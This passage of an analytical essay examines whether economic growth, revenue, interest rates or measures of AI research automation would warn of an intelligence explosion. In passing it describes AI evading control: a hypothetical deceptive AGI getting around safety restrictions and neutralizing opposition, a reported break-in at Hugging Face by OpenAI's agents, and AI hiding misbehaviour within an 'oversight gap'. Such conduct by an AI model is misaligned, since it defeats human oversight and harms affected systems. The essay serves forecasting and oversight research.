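The calculation also assumes AI does all the research. That isn't true yet, because OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out what has to happen while people still do part of the work.

Tadepalli objects that in the usual models a large enough crowd of weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would eventually outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI research instead consists of many tasks that all matter, and progress has to be fast enough in both *capability* and *efficiency*. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount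 of computing produces on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so the company automates more of its research without gaining more automated researchers. Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns to research effort, and both must exceed 1.

Capability passes fairly comfortably, with an estimate of 3.45. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research that still needs people. Efficiency barely passes, with a ratio of 1.07, because the computing needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli ran the model with many combinations of plausible inputs, the loop sustained itself in 49 percent of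 them, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. It is closer to a sign that the historical data can't settle the question. The result still suggests that the cost of running AI deserves as much attention as what it can do.

The model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which could be a tighter limit than either. If small experiments are informative enough, millions of automated researchers could make progress using the chips a company already owns. If they have to test ideas on models as large as the best current ones, most of them would be waiting for computing time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labor can substitute for computing, and their results range from not at all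 to quite easily, depending on the method. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and it is unclear whether they must.

Each trip around the loop also takes time, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the *generation time*. In an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, automated researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years they are infinitely fast. They can reach infinite speed only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. If the generation time has any minimum, AI can still improve faster than exponentially, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time.

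Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expected infinity, so the result doesn't make an intelligence explosion harmless. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and much could change between one model and the next. Ord points out that with larger jumps between releases, society would have no chance to learn from the harmful effects of AI systems of intermediate power.

In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), several economists and METR researchers review the possible limits: shortages of data, computing and experiments, and the possibility that AI's research skills won't carry over to other things. They conclude that the evidence for any of these isn't overwhelming, and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

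### How the loop could close the gaps

Suppose AI gains the skill of AI research first, and at today's pace would gain three others one, three and six years later. The table uses Chan and colleagues' figures, in which software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The last column adds an invented minimum of two months per doubling.

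| Gap at today's pace | Gap if nothing limits the loop | Gap if each doubling takes at least two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 months | 10 months |
| 3 years | 17 months | 21 months |
| 6 years | 19 months | 3 years |

The longest gaps shrink the most. Without a limit, skills that would have arrived three years apart arrive two months apart. The fork argument's second branch then becomes its first, because the skills arrive almost together even though they are no more alike than before. A deployment lag of three years would keep growth from responding in time. With the limit, the six-year gap shrinks only to about the length of the lag. The table somewhat overstates how much the gaps shrink, because it treats software as the only source of progress. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and more computing accounts for the rest.

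It also assumes that better AI research improves every other skill, which may be wrong. Ord notes that many models of the loop describe a "labour explosion," in which AI becomes cheaper and more plentiful but no more intelligent. A hundred million copies of today's AI researcher would be no more persuasive than one. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more than programming on slow, expensive real-world feedback. They think AI might become superhuman in a few areas, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time.

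Even if the skills arrive apart, economic growth might not have more time to pick up. A loop that mainly improved digital skills could bring hacking and AI research to superhuman levels within months of each other, while robotics, on which much of the economy depends, lagged years behind. That would be worse for anyone watching GWP than either of Kokotajlo's branches in its pure form.

### Persuasion and codebreaking

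Two results from 2026 show AI gaining strategically relevant skills before growth reflects them. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is on Bostrom's list of superpowers, but canvassing is such a small industry that GDP would hardly change if AI took over all of it.

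*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Kokotajlo's scenario of degraded public reasoning would look more likely if covert persuasion had worked. His other scenarios involve persuading a few powerful people rather than the public, which neither study tested.

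In the other, more recent case, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced on December 5 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This fits Jones's argument closely, because a single mathematical skill was enough to find flaws in encryption, which banks, governments and ordinary websites all rely on. The discovery gave the companies almost nothing to sell. If it shows up in GDP at all, it may be as extra spending on replacement software.

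Neither case shows a point of no return. AI's skill at persuasion hasn't stopped people from debating or regulating AI. The two companies say that the cryptographic weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, so there is a safe alternative. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. The outcome could have been much worse if the first people to find the weaknesses had wanted to exploit them.

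### When growth comes first

The opposite order is also plausible. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three paths:

- **Silent intelligence explosion**: AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and people suddenly face extremely advanced and possibly hostile agents.
- **Turbocharged economy**: AI carries out increasingly ambitious tasks and raises growth in many industries. People learn by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability, and an intelligence explosion starts in earnest only later.
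- **Epistemics first**: AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does much by itself.

Economic growth would give good warning on the turbocharged path but none on the silent path. If changes in information and decision-making came first, growth might not matter much as a warning. People with good AI advice could follow the situation better than any statistic would let them, and people with misleading advice might misread the statistics too.

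Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because a world that hasn't changed much is easier to imagine. Today's AI already seems close to able to transform important parts of society. Like Christiano, Forethought expects AI somewhat short of AGI to cause a lot of change. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough.

These are good reasons to expect something to change before an intelligence explosion, but not necessarily GWP. In the year since Forethought published them, AI has become much better at software and research, while only a quarter of US businesses use it and world growth has slowed. If the economy is going to speed up sharply before an intelligence explosion, it will have to start soon or AI research will have to slow down.

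Forethought adds that people can influence the order. They could move away from the silent path by speeding up uses of AI that help them coordinate, or by making safety research easier to automate. Even if growth came first, a boom might leave governments struggling to keep up, many workers without jobs, and small elites making important decisions.

The objection that some growth should come first doesn't depend on any particular path. It rests on the claim that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic. Suppose 20 skills raise output, four others could cause a point of no return, and they all arrive in random order. There is an 83 percent chance that the first to arrive is a useful one, and on average four useful skills arrive before the first dangerous one.

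Whether anyone would see the growth depends on how fast the skills arrive. If a new skill arrives every six months, the first dangerous one comes after two and a half years on average. With a three-year deployment lag, none of the earlier skills has affected the growth statistics by then. If a skill arrives only once a year, the first dangerous one comes after five years on average, and the skills from the first two years have affected growth by then. If each of those makes a twentieth of all tasks almost free, annual growth is about five percentage points higher.

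The number of dangerous skills needed matters even more. If losing control requires all four, the last arrives after ten years on average, even at one new skill every six months. By then, 16 of the 20 useful skills exist and growth has been rising for more than six years. So the objection is strong if progress is slow or a takeover requires all four skills, and weak if progress is fast and one skill is enough.

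The skills won't arrive in a random order, because developers are working hardest on programming and AI research, which would make some of the dangerous skills arrive sooner.

A small AI sector could still show up in growth if it expanded quickly. A commenter on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. At 10 percent of output, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth. At 1 percent, it adds only half a point to one point, which is easy to mistake for a good year, and it needs at least three more years to reach 10 percent. Growth is therefore informative mainly about AI that has to become a big industry before it is dangerous.

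### Europe before the Industrial Revolution

In Kokotajlo's historical precedent, the skills arrived apart. Europe's ships, weapons and organization made it dominant by 1700, long before world growth took off around 1850. If AI is like the Industrial Revolution but faster, as Christiano has suggested, the equivalent of the colonial conquests could happen before growth noticeably speeds up.

The commenter who disputed these dates used population as a rough substitute for output, and the figures differ a good deal between countries.

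| Annual population growth | 1000 to 1500 | 1500 to 1700 | 1700 to 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Britain's growth nearly tripled after 1500, which supports the commenter. Spain is better evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because it conquered Mexico and much of the rest of the Americas in the 16th century while its population grew hardly any faster than before. An Aztec official with perfect statistics for every country in 1518 could not have used them to predict Cortés's conquest. So watching growth in the most advanced countries instead of the whole world doesn't help much if the country that takes over isn't the one growing fastest.

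They also disagreed about how an observer would have seen the early growth. The commenter suggested that, scaled down to modern speeds, the history looks like US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. Kokotajlo's imaginary observer would admit that a new era might be starting only at the end of the seven-year doubling. Kokotajlo thought this was fair if a pandemic or an economic crisis had come first, because respectable economists could call the growth a recovery until about year five. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, which isn't far above the latest quarterly figure for the United States. But a seven-year doubling means about 10 percent a year, and it's hard to believe that everyone would ignore that for five years. Both thought the scenario was plausible, so they disagreed mostly about how alert people would be.

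Garfinkel found most estimates of growth before the modern era extremely unreliable. One widely used series for the period from 10,000 to 400 BC seems to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found little evidence that growth had been speeding up steadily for thousands of years, and thought a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution fit the data at least as well. If so, earlier growth gave almost no sign of the change to come. A commenter replied that continuous acceleration fits the data after 1500, which are better, and this would mean that the conquests happened when growth was already rising.

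On either reading, the conquests began well before the sharpest rise in growth, so Kokotajlo is right that power can shift first. But nobody was calculating GDP in 1700, and the gap lasted generations. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since it's unclear what in colonial history corresponds to an AI that escapes its makers' control.

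## Which measures would give warning

People measure takeoff with economic growth for three purposes. Christiano's doubling test uses growth to define "slow takeoff." A government might watch GWP for warning of danger. A historian in 2060 might use it as a record of when AI changed the economy. The fork argument is about timing, so it most weakens the case for using growth as a warning and has very little effect on the case for using it as a record.

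### Three uses of a measure

A warning has to come early enough for somebody to act on it. Suppose officials want two quarters of unusual growth before they believe growth has changed, statisticians need a month to publish the later figure, and a law takes a year to pass. Growth would then have to pick up 19 months before the point of no return. That probably won't happen if the skills arrive together, and it may not happen even if they arrive at different times.

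Whatever order the skills arrived in, any surviving economists could look back and check whether output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. They would then know whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right about the economy. They couldn't use growth figures to work out when people lost control, just as they can't use them to date the moment when European dominance became irreversible.

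A definition can also come late, but it has to sort possible futures usefully. People care whether a takeoff is slow mostly because a slow one gives them time to learn and prepare. A short forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, describes a future that the doubling test sorts badly. In it, regulation holds growth down, as Yudkowsky expects, even though AI tools become very strong. The same rules probably wouldn't keep those tools out of AI safety research, so safety researchers would have much of what they wanted from a slow takeoff without the economic boom. The fork argument therefore counts against growth as a definition when skills arrive or take effect at different times, because growth reflects only some of them.

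### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Kokotajlo would rather define slow takeoff by what people hope to get from it. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he considers the *crucial period*, the time leading up to the first major point of no return that AI could cause. A takeoff is slower the more fully that period meets five conditions:

- **Warning shots**: AI causes smaller failures that people can learn from before it causes a catastrophic one.
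- **Diverse systems**: the AI systems that matter aren't all adjusted copies of the same model.
- **Awareness of risk**: many more people worry about AI, and they worry much more.
- **Many competing projects**: several groups are making progress, and no small number of them dominates.
- **A visibly changing world**: important things are happening fast, and new technology has upset people's strategic expectations.

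This definition and the doubling test give different results in two of Kokotajlo's scenarios. In one, businesses take years to deploy AI, but a deceptive AGI needs much less time to neutralize its opposition. The crucial period meets all five conditions for a slow takeoff. But the robots and self-driving cars from several years earlier reach wide use only when far more advanced technology already exists, so growth speeds up all at once and the takeoff is fast by the doubling test.

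The scenario with the $10,000-an-hour AGI is the reverse, because the takeoff is slow by the doubling test but people have almost no chance to respond. A single government project dominates, so there are few competitors and little variety, and the point of no return follows soon after the AGI exists. The AGI is better than people at science and at predicting human behavior, but worse at recognizing and handling objects. It may have won over the government by agreeing to restrictions that supposedly made it safe, and the time it then needs to get around them helps make the takeoff slow.

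Kokotajlo expects the two definitions to agree more often than not, but thinks the correlation is probably not very strong. His definition also lets people ask whether some of the conditions might hold without the others, which is useful because the conditions aren't equally reassuring. Many competing projects make it harder for one group to seize power, but also make it harder for everyone to slow down. Rapid change might alert people to the danger or leave them too busy to deal with it.

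The conditions are hard to score, however, as events in 2026 show. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was surely a warning shot, and OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. But nobody has said how many such incidents there must be, or how much people must learn from them, for a takeoff to count as slow. Diversity is also hard to judge, because several companies build leading models but nearly all the models use the transformer design. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow. They also can't be sure they are in the crucial period until it is over.

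Kokotajlo accepts this drawback in exchange for a definition that captures what matters. He is right to do so for planning, but the doubling test is still better for a bet or a forecasting tournament because the losers will have to admit they lost.

### Revenue and wages

A commenter on the post about extreme growth notes that GDP didn't show computers replacing typists, and asks what would have. The obvious candidates are the number of typists and their pay. Narrow measures like these can show a change that isn't visible in a national total.

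AI companies' revenue is one measure that would give warning. It rises as soon as customers find AI worth paying for, even if they haven't yet reorganized their businesses around it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

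World output could hardly have shown this. The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so if AI revenue tripled from $100 billion to $300 billion, it would add less than 0.2 percent, even if customers didn't cut back on anything else.

Faster revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress is speeding up. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If those rates stayed at 3.5-fold and tenfold, the companies' combined revenue would grow about 4.2-fold a year when Anthropic had a tenth of it and about 6.8-fold when Anthropic had half, even though neither company's growth had sped up. Todd's main question was whether Anthropic could keep up its usual rate once it was the larger part of the industry. By November, Patel and Christiano were discussing why revenue growth had slowed while METR was reporting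 faster technical progress.

Revenue and progress can diverge because competition holds prices below what AI is worth to customers. A more worrying reason is that a company with limited chips has to divide them between customers and its own research. If its AI becomes good enough to speed up that research, the company may move chips away from customers, and its revenue growth could slow just as the danger increases. Revenue also gives no warning of a skill that nobody sells.

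Wages in jobs exposed to AI can mislead too, because they may rise before they fall. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI takes over nine. The worker can then spend all day on the tenth and do up to ten times as much work, so employers may pay more. Once AI can do the tenth task too, employers need not pay a worker more than the AI costs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). If the skills arrive together, wages might therefore give no warning until the last few months. If they arrive at different times, wages and employment could show which occupations AI has mastered, but not whether it can also take control of a government.

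### Investment, share prices and interest rates

Investment and asset prices depend on what people expect, so they can change before output does. Companies order chips and build data centers because they think customers will want them in two or three years. A share price can respond to a new model within minutes, before anyone deploys it.

Investment is also a direct cause of AI progress, since developers need the chips it buys for training and experiments. That makes it relevant to both branches of the fork argument. But it shows how much computing power there will be, not what AI will be able to do with it. The same data center could serve customers, train a new model or run automated researchers.

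Expectations can also be wrong. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid far more optical fiber than anyone soon needed, and many went bankrupt. Their investors correctly expected the internet to be important but overestimated how quickly it would pay. An AI investment boom could likewise collapse while the technology kept improving, and someone watching investment would wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

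Interest rates have an unusual advantage, because they should rise whether investors expect a boom or a disaster. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the simplest economic model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth in income per person + yearly chance of catastrophe

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and impatience is how much people prefer to have things now. If impatience is 1 percent and expected growth is 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If expected growth rises to 10 percent, the rate goes to 11 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but people see a 5 percent chance each year that everyone will die, the rate is 8 percent. So an observer who doesn't know whether growth or danger will come first could still watch interest rates. The drawback is that a rise wouldn't reveal which of the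 two investors had in mind.

*AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 essay, used this reasoning to argue that markets were not pricing in AI of this kind within 30 years, whether or not it shared human goals. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) If Christiano's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are about right, market prices in 2023 were badly wrong, but the prices may prove more accurate than the forecasts.

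Markets are an unreliable source of warning. Someone who correctly predicts the end of the world can't profit from it afterward. They could borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few people do, and a mistake would ruin them. The signal is also likely to be small at first. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that growth will rise from 2 to 10 percent for the last three years of a ten-year bond. In the simple model, that raises the bond's yearly rate by only about half a percentage point. Central banks, wars and government borrowing can easily move rates that much.

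Share prices and interest rates also won't reflect an AI company's strongest systems if it keeps them secret, because investors will know only about the weaker ones it sells.

### Tracking the automation of AI research

Evidence from inside AI companies avoids some of these problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures, which fall into four groups.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Typical weakness |
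|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; computing needed to reach a fixed score | Real research is messier than a test |
| Surveys | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up; AI's role in major decisions | Answers are subjective |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Some defects and attempts escape notice |
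| Organization | Number of researchers; division of computing; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Figures change for unrelated reasons |

Computing's share of research spending is fairly easy to calculate from a company's accounts. A company that spends $100 million on researchers and $300 million on computing has a share of 75 percent. The share should rise if AI takes over work from researchers, but it would also rise, to 86 percent, if the company doubled its computing budget for a larger training run without automating any work. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking how much computing the company uses for its own AI agents, compared with training and serving customers.

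OpenAI's experience in August shows why that division matters. After the company tightened security around its Astra model, the computing it gave to Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59 percent within a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing, so the total would have shown almost no change.

Several of the proposed measures concern danger more directly than any economic figure could. Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much people provide. The gap grows if AI makes more important decisions, or hides more of its misbehavior, while fewer researchers check its work. GWP growth would not show whether this gap is growing.

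As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the measures have a serious weakness as warnings, because many of them show only automation that has already happened. Progress may also depend on one last task that still needs people, such as choosing the direction of research. By the weak-link formula used for the economy, making 95 percent of research tasks infinitely productive speeds up research at most twentyfold, while making 99 percent infinitely productive speeds it up at most a hundredfold. The measured share of automation would rise by only four percentage points while the maximum speed of research rose fivefold.

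### What AI companies now report

AI companies have begun to publish some of these figures. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. In October, the agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher and the median researcher used $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Spending roughly quadrupled while running time less than doubled, so the apparent speed of automation depends heavily on which figure is used. OpenAI expects overall research progress to lag behind such measures.

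Where research ideas come from may be more revealing, because coming up with them could be the last task that needs people. In August, high-level planning still made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

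Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and where the computing goes. Anthropic sorts research tasks by level of automation. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude also supplied the ratings, so the results partly depend on its judgment of its own role.

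According to the same report, Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look and passed the 50 or so most urgent to people. This leaves AI to do nearly all the oversight of AI, though it may be a sensible use of reviewers' time.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving, and people disagree about how to convert them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's reasoning implies about 40 times, while Redwood Research guesses about five times and thinks a model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight. A fourfold gain in productivity would therefore be nearly enough by Redwood Research's guess, but far too little by Anthropic's reasoning.

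Counting code has a similar problem. A commenter discussing an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa considers researchers who split their time equally between coding and work that AI can't speed up. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as much research. If they produce far more than twice as much code, much of the extra code must be adding little. They may be testing more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

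### An outside check on Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious obstacle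 to further acceleration over the next year.

This is probably the best public evidence that AI research is speeding up, and it appeared while world economic growth was slowing. But it came out 13 months after the acceleration began. The public also has to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

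The result matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Chan and colleagues describe it, sets a threshold at two years of earlier progress compressed into one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody can reliably tell 1.97 from 2 when the plausible range is 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that intends to act on such a threshold should start preparing well below it.

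Surveys are of limited use. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and framing and partly because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. Controlled experiments are better, but they become less reliable over time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some software developers refused to join a trial, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to make that work much faster, so the trial probably underestimated AI's effect. Other developers were running several agents at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a useful measure.

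OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the most sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their computing power, confidentially to governments. They also want outsiders to check the data, since a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated.

Even perfect figures on AI research would miss some dangers. A model might help someone design a virus before it was much use as an AI researcher. If the skills arrive at different times, governments also need direct tests of hacking, persuasion and biology, and need to replace each test as models approach the maximum score.

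| Measure | When it moves | If the skills arrive together | If the skills arrive apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | After businesses use AI widely | Too late, unless AI stays mediocre for years | Useful only if economic skills come well before dangerous ones |
| AI company revenue | When customers start paying | Some notice, but little if companies keep their best AI for research | Misses skills that nobody sells |
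| Wages in exposed jobs | Sometimes up first, then down | May fall only at the end | Show which jobs AI can do, but not what else it can do |
| AI investment | Before output | Early, but a poor guide to dates | Early, but no guide to which skill comes next |
| Share prices and interest rates | When investors change their minds | Early only if investors know what companies have built | The same, and interest rates can't separate a boom from a disaster |
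| Automation of AI research | During the research, though publication takes longer | The most relevant sign, but possibly only months ahead | Misses dangers that don't need automated research |
| Tests of dangerous skills | When a model first shows the skill | Little time between the first result and the rest | The most relevant sign, but only for skills that somebody tests |
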